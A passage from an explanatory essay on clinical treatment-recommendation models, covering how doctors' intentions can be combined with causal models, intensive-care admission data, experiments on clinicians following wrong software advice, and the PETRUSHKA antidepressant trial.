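| Doctors alone | 70% | 65% | 67.5% |
| Combined | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The combined rule follows the doctor in type 1 and treats everyone in type 2. It cannot do worse than ignoring the intention or always following it, because it can do either and picks the better treatment for every combination of profile and intention. The proof does not assume that doctors choose treatments well.

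For some profiles, the best choice may even be the opposite of what the doctor intends. Stensrud and colleagues give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a 19th-century physician who investigated deaths from childbed fever in prestigious teaching wards. Doctors came to these wards from autopsies with unwashed hands, so women sent there for the best care would have been safer elsewhere. If a model produces such a result, the hospital should look for the reason before it reverses its doctors' decisions, because the model could be mistaken.

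### Finding the missing survival rates

Past records contain only half the survival rates in the first table. They show that 80% of treated type 1 patients survived, but not that 50% of them would have survived without treatment.

A randomized trial in the same population can supply the rest. Suppose it finds that 60% of type 1 patients survive with treatment. This is an average over the patients whom doctors would have treated and those they would not:

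E[Y(1)] = 0.5 × E[Y(1) | intended] + 0.5 × E[Y(1) | not intended]

The trial gives the left-hand side and the records give the 80% for patients whom doctors intended to treat, so

E[Y(1) | not intended] = (0.60 − 0.5 × 0.80) / 0.5 = 0.40

The same calculation for untreated patients gives (0.55 − 0.5 × 0.60) / 0.5 = 0.50.

An analyst who used only observational records and assumed no hidden confounding would get the wrong answer. The analyst would take 80% as the survival rate with treatment for everyone in type 1, including the patients whom doctors chose not to treat, and would recommend treating all of them. A model that assumes no hidden confounding assumes that the doctor's intention adds nothing to the records. As Stensrud and colleagues point out, doctors who say that they rely on something useful outside the records are therefore disputing that assumption.

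The trial can also show that doctors have such information. Without hidden confounding, survival under the doctors' choices in type 1 would have to lie between 55% and 60%, the trial's survival rates for treating nobody and treating everybody. It is 70%. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2022) outline a test based on this idea in a preprint, but question its practical value because it would often have little power.

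Most trials do not record what the doctor would have done. Researchers could ask the doctor before randomizing each patient, which would give all the survival rates directly. They could also randomize patients to treatment, no treatment or the doctor's choice. In type 2, doctors' choices would give 65% survival and treating everyone would give 70%, so the hospital should treat everyone.

The subtraction works only when there are two treatments. With the five classes of diabetes drug, a trial would give the average result for each drug, but each equation would still have several unknown terms, so the trial would also have to record the doctor's intention.

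An instrumental variable can sometimes replace the trial. Stensrud and colleagues reanalyse a study in Sumatra in which researchers randomly chose villages to be offered vitamin A for young children. Among children who took it when offered, vitamin A raised 12-month survival by an estimated 0.32 percentage points. For the other children, the data were consistent with anything from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 0.69. The data can therefore support a recommendation for one intention but provide little information about the other.

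### Prompt admission in 48 hospitals

The main case study concerns patients who get worse on an ordinary ward. Stensrud and colleagues used data resampled from a study of 48 hospitals in the British National Health Service in 2010–2011, covering 13,011 patients whom staff had assessed for intensive care. The treatment was admission within four hours, and the outcome was survival for seven days. The recorded characteristics were age, sex and a score for organ failure.

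Harris, Singer and colleagues (2018) explain in *Impact on mortality of prompt admission to critical care*, the report of the original study, that a randomized trial of prompt admission is considered unethical. Adjusting for recorded differences between patients is possible but does not work well. In *Does transfer to intensive care units reduce mortality?*, Keele, Harris and Grieve (2019) adjusted for three detailed severity scores in the same 13,011 patients. Patients transferred to intensive care still had a seven-day mortality 3.5 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 5.1). Keele and colleagues consider it implausible that intensive care harmed these patients overall, and suspect that doctors had admitted patients who were sicker in ways the scores did not capture.

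Both teams therefore used free beds as an instrument. Doctors admit fewer patients when the unit is nearly full, and a patient's condition should not depend on how many beds are free. Keele and colleagues found that doctors admitted 42.4% of patients when more beds were free and 33.8% when fewer were. Using this instrument, they estimated that transfer lowered seven-day mortality by 6.2 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 40.7 to a rise of 28.3.

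Stensrud and colleagues learned each rule from 60% of their data and estimated its results in the other 40%:

| Rule | Estimated seven-day survival |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 86% (85 to 86) |
| Records only | 93% (40 to 100) |
| Records and doctor's intention | 97% (77 to 100) |
| Records, intention and free beds | 98% (77 to 100) |

The order of the results fits the theory, but the intervals for all three learned rules include the doctors' 86%, so the study does not show that the combined rule saves more patients. An increase in survival from 86% to 97% would cut deaths within a week from 14% to 3%, which is hard to believe because about half of such deaths in the original study occurred after admission to critical care. Stensrud and colleagues warn against strong conclusions.

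The last row uses the number of free beds to interpret the doctor's answer. If doctors admit almost anyone on a quiet day but only the sickest patients on a busy one, a decision to admit on a busy day suggests that the patient is very ill.

### Problems with the instrument and the data

As in the appendicitis study, the instrument must affect patients only through the treatment. This assumption would fail if a crowded unit gave worse care. Keele and colleagues checked patients whom staff almost always or almost never transferred, and found no link between free beds and deaths in either group. This is reassuring, although they could have missed a small effect.

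Another assumption is harder to defend. To estimate survival under each rule, Stensrud and colleagues assume that free beds change the chance of admission by the same amount for all patients with the same recorded characteristics, whatever their unrecorded condition. Their own illustration contradicts this, because free beds do not change the sickest patients' chance of admission if doctors admit them every day.

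The original data also cast doubt on it. Among patients whom the assessor recommended for critical care, 53% were admitted promptly when the unit had at least two free beds, compared with 23% when it was full. Among patients without a recommendation, only 2% were admitted promptly overall, so bed availability could hardly have changed their admission rate by 30 points. Age, sex and an organ failure score are unlikely to explain this difference between the two groups.

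The method also uses the treatment patients received as a record of what the doctor intended. In the original study, only 49% of patients recommended for critical care were admitted promptly, and some of the rest may have waited because there was no bed. If a doctor answers the software's question with what the patient needs, rather than what would happen that night, the answer means something different from the variable in the training data.

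The reported rates of prompt admission also differ, without explanation. Stensrud and colleagues report that 10,478 of 13,011 patients (80.5%) were admitted promptly, while Harris and colleagues report 2,411 of 12,380 (19.5%). The two shares add up to 100%, so the treatment labels may have been switched. A switch alone would not change the estimated survival rates, because the calculation treats the two options symmetrically, but it would reverse any advice read from the model. A validation team should check such labels with the clinicians who collected the data.

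The assessor's recommendation reflects intention more closely than admission does, and some evidence suggests it carries useful information. Harris and colleagues estimated that prompt admission lowered 90-day mortality by 16.2 percentage points (1.1 to 31.3) among patients recommended for critical care. The estimate for all patients was 7.4 points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). The assessors may have identified patients who would benefit more, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish this.

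Doctors' intentions may be less reliable for older patients. After adjustment for severity, doctors were less likely to recommend critical care for patients over 80 (odds ratio 0.61, 0.53 to 0.71). Yet an instrumental-variable analysis of 4,596 patients estimated a larger benefit from transfer in those over 75 (Grieve, O'Neill and colleagues, 2019, *Analysis of Benefit of Intensive Care Unit Transfer for Deteriorating Ward Patients*). Doctors may have been considering the patient's wishes or quality of life, which 28-day mortality does not measure. But if they were underestimating the benefit, a rule that always deferred to them would repeat the mistake, whereas a combined rule could correct it.

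A rule that admits more patients also needs more beds. Giving one patient the last bed can delay another patient's admission. This breaks the assumption that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and the estimates do not account for such effects.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The software has to record the doctor's intention before showing any advice. Otherwise the doctor's answer may partly repeat the recommendation and no longer mean what it meant in the training data. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) argue more generally that recommendations have to be designed with people's responses to them in mind.

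The combined rule also requires doctors to keep choosing patients as they did when the rule was learned. Suppose new doctors still intend to treat half the type 1 patients, but cannot tell who will benefit. A combined rule learned from their predecessors would still follow the new doctors' intentions, and survival in type 1 would fall to 57.5%. Overall survival would be about 64%, below the 65% from treating everyone. The records-only rule would be unaffected because it does not depend on how doctors choose. Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking doctors what they would have intended before they learned of the study's results, but doctors may find that hard to answer.

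The guarantee covers only the true best rule, and the subtraction used to estimate that rule can magnify errors. If doctors intend to treat 90% of patients, an error of 2 percentage points in the trial's average becomes an error of 20 points for the remaining 10%. The same problem would arise if the trial's patients were healthier than the hospital's. If treated type 1 patients in the trial had a survival rate of 70% instead of 60%, the formula would estimate that 60% of those whom doctors would leave untreated would survive if treated, when the true rate is 40%. Treatment would then appear to make no difference to them.

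The argument supports only a defined way of combining model and doctor, not ordinary decision support in general. Suppose the software in the invented example recommends treatment for everyone and doctors may override it. If they accept the advice for type 1 patients and override it for type 2 patients, survival is 60% in type 1 and 65% in type 2. The overall rate is 62.5%, which is lower than either the software or the doctors would achieve alone. When doctors can override freely, the result depends on which advice they reject, and only experiments can show that.

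Stensrud and colleagues describe a version that leaves the final decision with the doctor. The software shows its recommendation for each possible intention, so doctors can check their plan without revealing it. If the software always recommends what the doctor intends, this confirms the doctor's judgement. If the recommendation differs from the plan, the doctor can reconsider. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds once doctors are free to depart from the rule. Studying this arrangement would require asking doctors for their intention both before and after they see the advice.

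Doctors' intentions are even harder to use when decisions are repeated. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, argue that doctors have little reason to think carefully about their intention once an algorithm makes the decisions. The intentions they report may also become less reliable if the algorithm's decisions repeatedly contradict them. This would be a serious problem for a sepsis model that required doctors to enter their intention every four hours.

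Laurendeau and colleagues propose letting doctors decide until the estimated benefit of switching to the algorithm is large enough. The algorithm then takes over, using the intentions recorded up to that point. The switch can come at different times for different patients, and the best rule of this kind does at least as well as doctors alone or an algorithm based only on the records. They illustrate the approach with a trial of 630 patients with chronic back pain. The trial did not record the physicians' recommendations, so they consider a hypothetical setting with observational data from another 1,000 patients. Their rule therefore still needs testing in real care.

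### Testing whether experts know more than the records

A validation team can also test whether doctors' judgements contain information that an algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that pairs patients with the same or very similar records and randomly swaps the doctors' judgements within each pair. If the real judgements predict outcomes better than nearly all the swapped versions, the doctors must be using information outside the records.

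Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was highly competitive with the physicians' assessments, but the physicians seemed to use information that the score did not include. They conclude that an algorithm's accuracy alone does not justify automating a task. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) builds on this idea by using expert judgement to separate patients an algorithm cannot distinguish.

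This work concerns predictions of outcomes, so passing the test does not show that doctors know who benefits from treatment. A doctor might recognize that one of two seemingly similar patients is much sicker, even though treatment would help both equally. Showing that doctors' intentions predict benefit requires a trial, an instrumental variable or an untestable assumption.

### Deferring to doctors without a trial

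Some researchers have tried to combine models and doctors using observational records alone. In a deferral system, software makes the decision for some patients and leaves the rest to a doctor. The heart failure team did something similar by making no recommendation for patients whose estimated effect could be either a benefit or a harm.

Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams*, set a limit on how strong the hidden confounding could be and train the system to allow for it. They prove that the system can improve on both the algorithm and the human working alone. Gutman and colleagues also cite a later method of this kind, *When to act and when to ask* (2024) by Ghoummaid and Shalit.

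In the invented example, the decision to defer to doctors depends on the limit, Γ. A simple system could compare the doctors' actual results with the worst plausible result of treating everyone, and defer unless the worst result is still better. At Γ = 1.5, the death rate with treatment could be at most 1.5 times as high among the patients whom doctors left untreated as among those they treated. For type 1, this means a death rate of up to 30% instead of 20%, so treating everyone would save at least 75% of patients, compared with 70% for the doctors. For type 2, it means up to 45% instead of 30%, so treating everyone might save only 62.5%, compared with 65% for the doctors. The system would therefore recommend treatment for type 1 and defer to the doctors for type 2.

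| Limit on hidden confounding | Type 1 | Type 2 | Actual overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 (none) | Treat everyone | Treat everyone | 65% |
| Γ = 1.5 | Treat everyone | Defer to doctors | 62.5% |
| Γ = 3 | Defer to doctors | Defer to doctors | 67.5% |

With a limit of 1.5, the system defers to the doctors for the wrong patients. Confounding makes treatment look most beneficial in type 1, so the system makes the decision where the doctors know more. A limit of 3 covers the real confounding, but the system then defers for every patient and adds nothing to the doctors' decisions. More sophisticated methods may do better, but they also need a limit that the records cannot supply. A trial could help set the limit, as with hormone therapy, but in this example it would also supply the missing survival rates, so the hospital could use the combined rule instead.

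## Experiments with doctors: do they catch wrong advice?

Doctors who are free to override a model can make two kinds of mistake. They can follow its advice even when their own evidence points the other way, a tendency called automation bias, or they can dismiss good advice and waste what the model has learned. Four experiments have studied how doctors respond to treatment advice, three from 2021 to 2023 and one from 2026. In all four, clinicians made decisions about cases on a computer, so no patient's care depended on their decisions.

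### Following wrong advice and ignoring good advice

To measure automation bias directly, researchers need cases with a known right answer. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, created such cases for depression. For each of five invented patients, five experts rated 24 antidepressants as good (1 point), fair (0.5) or poor (0) choices. Then 220 US clinicians, 89% of whom worked in psychiatry, each chose drugs in 17 scenarios.

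Five scenarios came without advice. The other 12 included a recommendation that the researchers had written but presented as coming from a machine-learning model. They deliberately made one in three recommendations wrong. For a patient with hypertensive heart disease, for example, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, a less suitable choice according to guidelines.

| Advice | Average score (95% confidence interval) |
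|---|---|
| None | 0.357 (0.333 to 0.381) |
| Correct | 0.384 (0.365 to 0.403) |
| Wrong | 0.299 (0.275 to 0.322) |

Wrong advice significantly lowered the score, but correct advice did not significantly raise it. Clinicians rated wrong advice as slightly less helpful than correct advice (3.40 versus 3.52 out of 5), so they may have had some sense that it was worse. Their confidence in their own choices stayed about the same, at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 5.

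A rough calculation suggests that the group made both kinds of mistake. Suppose some clinicians adopt the advice and the rest choose as they would have alone. Adopting correct advice scores 1, so the rise from 0.357 to 0.384 implies only about 4% adopted it. Adopting wrong advice scores 0, so the fall to 0.299 implies about 16% did. These shares are imprecise, but most clinicians clearly gained little from correct advice.

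On these figures, a tool would have to be right more than about 68% of the time to improve clinicians' scores. The simulated model was right 67% of the time, and clinicians scored almost the same with its advice (0.356) as without it. The model alone would have scored 0.667. Even if it had been right 90% of the time, the clinicians' average would have risen only to about 0.376.

When wrong recommendations came with an explanation that listed four aspects of the patient's history, the average score was 0.262, compared with 0.298 for wrong recommendations without an explanation. That difference could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that the explanation lowered scores. The average was somewhat better, at 0.327, when the explanation was based on prescribing rules, but this could also be due to chance.

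The experiment has other limits. Jacobs and colleagues measured agreement with five experts from the northeastern United States, not whether patients recovered. Experienced prescribers scored only 0.357 without advice, so reasonable clinicians may often have disagreed with the experts. The researchers also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so participants could not learn how reliable any one model was.

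Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning were more confident but scored lower, so familiarity did not protect them from poor choices. Those who said they were "not at all familiar" with it agreed with the recommendation 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were "extremely familiar".

Doctors can also miss errors in AI diagnostic advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In a radiology study they cite, specialists rejected poor advice much more often than other doctors did, but it sometimes misled them too.

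### How far advice moves sepsis treatment

Nobody knows the right dose for most patients with sepsis, so researchers can usually measure only how advice changes doctors' decisions. In a 2023 experiment, Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. After four practice cases, each doctor saw 12 more. Some showed only patient data. Others also showed the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or the AI Clinician's recommended doses with an explanation.

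The table gives the average change from the doses that doctors prescribed without added information.

| Added information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI Clinician's doses | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI Clinician's doses with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

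The AI Clinician's advice significantly changed prescriptions, and the explanation had no measurable further effect. The figures give only the size of each change, so 90 ml could mean more fluid or less. They are also a poor test of whether doctors trust software more than colleagues, because the AI Clinician's doses differed from those of other doctors.

Doctors' prescriptions varied more when the suggested dose was higher than the dose they gave unaided, and less when it was lower.

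Afterwards, the doctors said they were not very likely to use such a system, although its advice had just influenced their prescriptions. Doctors still in training rated their likelihood of using it at 2.55 out of 5 on average, and senior doctors at 2.16. Doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were also had no relation to how closely they followed the explained advice. A hospital therefore cannot find out how software affects its doctors just by asking them.

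Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, examined how doctors decide what to do with such advice. They rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records and asked 24 intensive care clinicians at one US hospital system to think aloud about four patients. One case had no advice. For all the cases, the researchers deliberately chose moments when the model disagreed with what most doctors had done. They sorted the clinicians into four groups:

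| Response | Clinicians | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept their own plan every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted, changed or delayed parts of the advice |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted or rejected the advice as a whole |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

One clinician who negotiated did not object to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest to appropriate reliance, because these clinicians saw several reasonable options and could use what they knew about the patient. But negotiation makes the model's effect harder to evaluate. If the model recommends a vasopressor without fluid and the doctor gives both, the model's estimate for its recommendation no longer applies.

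Clinicians' choices fully matched the model's advice in 42% of cases when they saw it, compared with 33% when they did not. They rated explained advice as more useful than unexplained advice but did not follow it more often. They always saw the unexplained advice first, so growing familiarity with the software may account for some of the higher ratings.

Seniority did not clearly predict how clinicians responded. Both clinicians who trusted the advice were attending physicians, the most senior grade. Nagendran and colleagues also found no clear link between experience and following the advice, so restricting the software to senior doctors would be a doubtful safeguard.

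### What changes a doctor's reasoning

Recommendations are only one way to use a model. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, first observed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 fellows, doctors completing their specialist training, to think aloud about four complicated sepsis cases. The software found the 100 most similar cases in past records and used them to produce eight kinds of information:

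- features typical of similar patients, and features that were unusual
- the risk of an event such as death, and whether that risk differed between treatments
- how often doctors had chosen a given treatment, and whether most had chosen the same one
- a possible treatment, and a recommended one

The screens combined these in different ways. The researchers identified 11 ways the information influenced the fellows, including prompting them to consider an alternative, second-guess a plan or choose between two treatments.

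Just mentioning a treatment could have a large effect on whether doctors considered it. One patient had needed increasing amounts of oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid. Of the 19 fellows whose screens mentioned diuretics, 12 considered giving them, compared with one of the six who saw no AI information. Nine of those 12 decided to give them.

Some fellows investigated further when the software flagged unusual features. In one patient, it flagged a history of heart valve disease, although her latest heart scan showed none. Four of the five fellows who saw this flag looked for more evidence and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. Features typical of similar patients had no visible influence on the fellows. Nagendran and colleagues had used a similar explanation, which may be part of why theirs had so little effect.

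Fellows sometimes came up with reasons for surprising information. In one case, the software indicated that stopping both fluids and vasopressors would give the best outcome. A fellow was puzzled at first, then suggested that a sedative might have lowered the patient's blood pressure and that the sepsis might be mild. That could be right, but doctors are more likely to stop both treatments in patients who are already recovering, so confounding could produce the same result. A doctor's ability to think of a plausible explanation is therefore weak protection against a biased estimate.

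The study did not measure whether any of these changes improved decisions. Only five or six fellows saw each combination of case and screen, so the counts are better evidence of how doctors can respond than of how often they respond that way.

### Why a wrong treatment is harder to notice than a wrong diagnosis

A biopsy, a scan or the course of the illness may later show that a software diagnosis was wrong. Wrong treatment advice is harder to discover because nobody sees what would have happened to the patient with the other treatment.

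Suppose 60% of patients recover on drug A and 50% on drug B, but a model recommends B. Of 100 patients who take B, 50 recover, which seems to confirm the advice. At least ten of the other 50 would have recovered on A, but the doctor cannot tell which ones and may blame their poor results on severe illness. A trial would need nearly 400 patients on each drug to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few doctors treat that many similar patients, and doctors do not assign drugs at random.

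Doctors may not learn the outcome of the treatment they chose. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* notes that many patients with depression never return to have their antidepressant adjusted, so clinicians usually have only "selective and anecdotal feedback". It suggests that AI could give them feedback from many patients. This would help if the model's estimates were sound, but if they were biased, the same error would appear in both the advice and the feedback that seemed to confirm it.

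Fast feedback solves only part of the problem. If a patient's blood pressure stays low after a litre of fluid, the doctor will try something else, but still won't know whether starting with a vasopressor would have been better.

Without good feedback, doctors struggle to learn when to distrust a model. In the 2023 sepsis study, Sivaraman and colleagues found that clinicians' trust rarely depended on the type of patient. The clinicians saw only three cases with advice and never learned the outcomes, so they had little chance to adjust. The researchers recommend that developers and medical experts test advice separately for particular kinds of patients, instead of expecting users to work out where it fails.

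### Explaining a number and justifying it

An explanation of a model's output usually lists the patient characteristics that influenced it most. This can help a doctor understand why the model produced a number, but it doesn't show whether that number correctly estimates the effect of treatment.

If doctors give a drug to older patients only when they are unusually fit, and the records do not include fitness, a model may estimate that the drug works especially well in older people. An accurate explanation of its prediction for an 80-year-old would list age as the main reason for the large predicted benefit. A doctor might find this convincing, although the apparent benefit comes from the unrecorded fitness of the older patients who were treated.

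The explanations in the two earlier sepsis experiments were even less relevant to the causal question. They described why the software had assigned a patient to one of its 750 groups, not why a particular dose would help patients in that group. One clinician in the 2023 study looked at a chart of the model's scores and asked whether a higher score meant better outcomes. "Well then I'm gonna have to go with that," the clinician said. But the scores came from the AI Clinician's method, so they depended on the same untested assumptions.

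In the 2026 study, fellows handling complex cases preferred what one called "true data", meaning concrete evidence from identifiable groups of patients. Such comparisons are easy to understand, but the software matched patients only on recorded information, so hidden confounding can still distort them.

Other information would help more in judging the assumptions:

| Information for the doctor | What it can reveal | What remains unknown |
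|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | How much chance could have affected the estimate | Whether there is hidden confounding |
| Number of similar patients who received each treatment | Whether the records allow a comparison | Why doctors chose each treatment |
| List of confounders in the model | Whether a known reason for treatment is missing | Reasons that nobody has thought of |
| Strength of hidden confounding needed to reverse the advice | How fragile the advice is | Whether confounding that strong exists |
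| Comparison with a randomized trial | Whether the estimate agrees with the trial | Whether it holds for patients outside the trial |

Both Sivaraman studies included information on how often doctors had chosen each treatment, but none of the four experiments tested the items in the last three rows. A doctor could quickly check a list of confounders against what they know about a patient. Interpreting a sensitivity analysis or a comparison with a trial takes longer, so the validation team should do most of that work before a hospital uses the model.

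### Proposals for better interfaces

Uncertainty ranges would help doctors recognize when the data cannot show which of two treatments is better. Neither Jacobs nor Nagendran included them, and Nagendran and colleagues suggest that doctors might follow advice more closely if it came with ranges. But a narrow range can make a confounded estimate look more reliable than it is, so the range should come with a statement that it accounts only for chance, not confounding.

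Doctors can also misread uncertainty as evidence that the choice does not matter. In the 2026 study, some fellows felt reassured when the software found no significant difference in deaths between treatments. But suppose 50 of the 100 similar patients received each treatment, and the true death rates were 30% and 20%. A statistical test would detect that difference only about one time in five.

The heart valve case gives some support for warnings about patients unlike those in the training data. Like the heart failure team, Sivaraman and colleagues withheld some advice. Their software gave no recommendation for a treatment that fewer than ten of the 100 similar patients had received. This frustrated some fellows, including one who said the interface "never really provided an answer". Even ten patients give only an imprecise estimate. If three of them died, the 95% confidence interval for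 the death rate would run from about 7% to 65%. Such warnings also can't detect differences in characteristics that weren't recorded.

Another proposal is to record the clinician's plan before showing the advice. Besides its formal value for combining doctors and models, this would let a hospital see how often advice changes a plan and in which direction. Some clinicians in the 2026 study said they wanted to form their own impression first. But a doctor who has committed to a plan may be less willing to change it, and many of the clinicians who ignored the advice in the 2023 study were already confident in their own choice. None of the four experiments compared recording a plan first with showing the advice immediately, so the benefit is plausible but untested.

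Zipperling, Schmidt and colleagues reviewed research and interviewed experienced physicians about how to present causal models in *Integrating Causal Machine Learning Into Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026). They derived eight design requirements and seven principles, then proposed nine features. They aim, among other things, to fit the software into clinical work and support trust, and they describe tensions over automation, responsibility and regulation.

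Interviews are a good way to learn which features would make software usable, but they cannot establish whether those features help doctors reject wrong advice. Jacobs and Nagendran both found that clinicians' opinions were a poor guide to their behaviour. Greater trust is useful only if the advice is reliable, so researchers should test these features with both correct and incorrect recommendations.

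### How much can individual review catch?

There are strong reasons to think that review by individual doctors is a weak safeguard. In the antidepressant experiment, wrong advice led to worse choices without making clinicians less confident. Doctors also rarely see evidence that a different treatment would have worked better, and they can find plausible reasons for a biased recommendation. If a model makes the same mistake for thousands of patients, each decision may look reasonable on its own, and the harm may be visible only in comparisons of large groups.

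One reply is that these experiments removed much of what doctors use to catch errors. Nagendran's participants spent about 80 seconds on each case and could not examine the patient. In the 2023 sepsis study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would want more bedside information, such as an ultrasound scan or a test of how raising the patient's legs affects blood flow. The teams that Sivaraman and colleagues observed in 2026 usually had four to ten members, including nurses and a pharmacist, who could question a plan. Doctors also often gave a small amount of treatment and watched the response before deciding what to do next.

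This reply is convincing for errors that depend on something visible in the patient, such as frailty or fluid overload, which a colleague may notice if the doctor does not. It is less convincing when the model is wrong about the average effect in a group, because examining one patient does not reveal that error.

Real care also has pressures the experiments lacked, such as interruptions and several patients needing attention at once, so doctors could do better or worse there than in the experiments. Researchers cannot ethically give deliberately wrong advice about real patients, but they could include it in a realistic simulation with a full team and a patient mannequin. They could then compare how often the team catches errors visible at the bedside with how often it catches errors in the estimated effect.

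## The PETRUSHKA antidepressant tool: testing model, clinician and patient together

The experiments with doctors measured the doctors' choices, not what happened to patients. A randomized trial in real care can measure both. PETRUSHKA, an online tool from the University of Oxford that helps doctors and patients choose an antidepressant, is one of the few tools of this kind tested in such a trial.

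### How the tool ranks antidepressants

Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025) describe the tool's two main data sources in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*. One is a set of 130 double-blind trials with about 40,000 participants, which compared 16 antidepressants with each other or with a placebo. The other is general practice records from England, from which the team selected 187,757 patients taking fluoxetine, the most commonly prescribed antidepressant.

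For each drug, the tool predicts how severe the patient's symptoms will be after eight weeks, how likely the patient is to stop taking the drug, and how likely each of 30 side effects is. The prediction for symptoms has two parts:

predicted score on drug X = predicted score on fluoxetine + difference between X and fluoxetine

The score on fluoxetine comes from the general practice records and depends on many characteristics, including age, body mass index, past treatment, childhood maltreatment, other illnesses and other medicines. The difference between the drugs comes from the trials and can vary with fewer characteristics, such as age, sex, severity of depression and symptoms like insomnia and anxiety.

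This division limits the harm from hidden confounding. For a given patient, the tool uses the same fluoxetine score for every drug, so that score cancels out when the tool compares two drugs. Confounding in the general practice records could make every predicted score too high or too low, but it cannot change which drug has the best score.

PETRUSHKA uses a simpler method to predict side effects and whether a patient will stop treatment than it does for symptoms. It estimates the patient's risk on a reference drug, then applies the same average odds ratio from the trials to everyone. The size of a drug's advantage can therefore differ between patients, but the same drug comes out better for all of them. This means PETRUSHKA is a treatment-effect model in the full sense only for symptoms.

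Patients' preferences enter when the tool combines these predictions into a score between 0 and 1. Symptoms, staying on treatment and side effects each count for a third. Patients indicate which side effects they most want to avoid, and their answers determine how the last third is divided. Here is an invented example, in which higher values are better:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 0.8 | 0.7 |
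| Staying on treatment | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Avoiding weight gain | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Avoiding sexual problems | 0.9 | 0.3 |

For a patient who cares only about weight gain, drug A scores (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2)/3 = 0.57 and drug B scores 0.77. For a patient who cares only about sexual problems, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.57. The predictions are the same for both patients, so PETRUSHKA's ranking reverses only because their preferences differ.

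The developers gave the three outcomes fixed, equal weights in the score, so patients cannot tell the tool that relief from depression matters more to them than any side effect. The score also treats the outcomes as independent, but side effects are a common reason for stopping an antidepressant, so they partly count twice.

Doctors can rule out unsuitable drugs before the tool produces its list. The doctor and patient then look together at the three highest-ranked drugs, with the predicted chances of the side effects the patient selected. The tool reveals a drug's name only after they choose it. The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* reports that the process takes three minutes.

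The project's 2019 protocol, *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression* (Tomlinson, Furukawa and colleagues), included a plan to validate the models on data held out from development, such as one region's records. Ostinelli and colleagues report only internal cross-validation, in which the predicted symptom scores on fluoxetine were off by an average of 4.56 points. This error does not show how accurately the models predict differences between drugs, which is where the aspirin models failed. The published validation therefore gave little reason to trust the personalized part of the ranking before the trial began.

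### What happened to the patients

*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 540 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the PETRUSHKA tool or usual care. The main analysis included 493 of them. Depression scores run from 0 to 27 and anxiety scores from 0 to 21, and higher scores mean worse symptoms.

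| Outcome | PETRUSHKA | Usual care | Adjusted comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped the drug within 8 weeks | 41 of 241 (17%) | 69 of 252 (27%) | Relative risk 0.62 (0.44 to 0.88) |
| Stopped because of side effects | 22 of 241 (9%) | 39 of 252 (16%) | Relative risk 0.59 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Depression score at 24 weeks | 7.1 | 9.2 | Difference −1.92 (−3.06 to −0.78) |
| Anxiety score at 24 weeks | 4.6 | 5.8 | Difference −1.39 (−2.26 to −0.52) |

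About one more patient in ten stayed on their first drug. This is useful because guidelines generally advise trying an antidepressant for six to eight weeks before changing it, and many patients stop sooner.

The evidence that patients became less depressed is weaker. Symptom scores did not differ significantly at eight weeks, and depression scores at 24 weeks were available for only 129 patients in each group, little more than half of those in the main analysis. The difference at 24 weeks would disappear if the missing patients in the PETRUSHKA group had scored about two points higher than the missing patients in usual care. This is possible, though there is no particular reason to expect it.

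Patients also knew whether the tool had helped choose their drug, and they rated their own symptoms. Assessors who did not know patients' groups found no significant difference in symptoms at 8 or 24 weeks, according to Psychiatric News' *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026). Expectations could also affect the main outcome, because a patient who believes a drug suits them personally may put up with two weeks of nausea that would make another patient stop. Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge that the missing data and the lack of double blinding limit the validity of their results.

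The benefit appeared in primary care, where 16% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group stopped the drug, compared with 28% in usual care. There was no significant difference among patients treated by psychiatrists. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) quotes an editorial by the psychiatrist Gregory Simon, who suggests that the tool may add less for psychiatrists because they have experience with a wider range of drugs. That is reasonable, but the trial included too few of their patients to test it well. Subtracting the primary care figures from the totals leaves 5 of 15 patients stopping in one group and 3 of 18 in the other.

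### What a trial of the whole arrangement can settle

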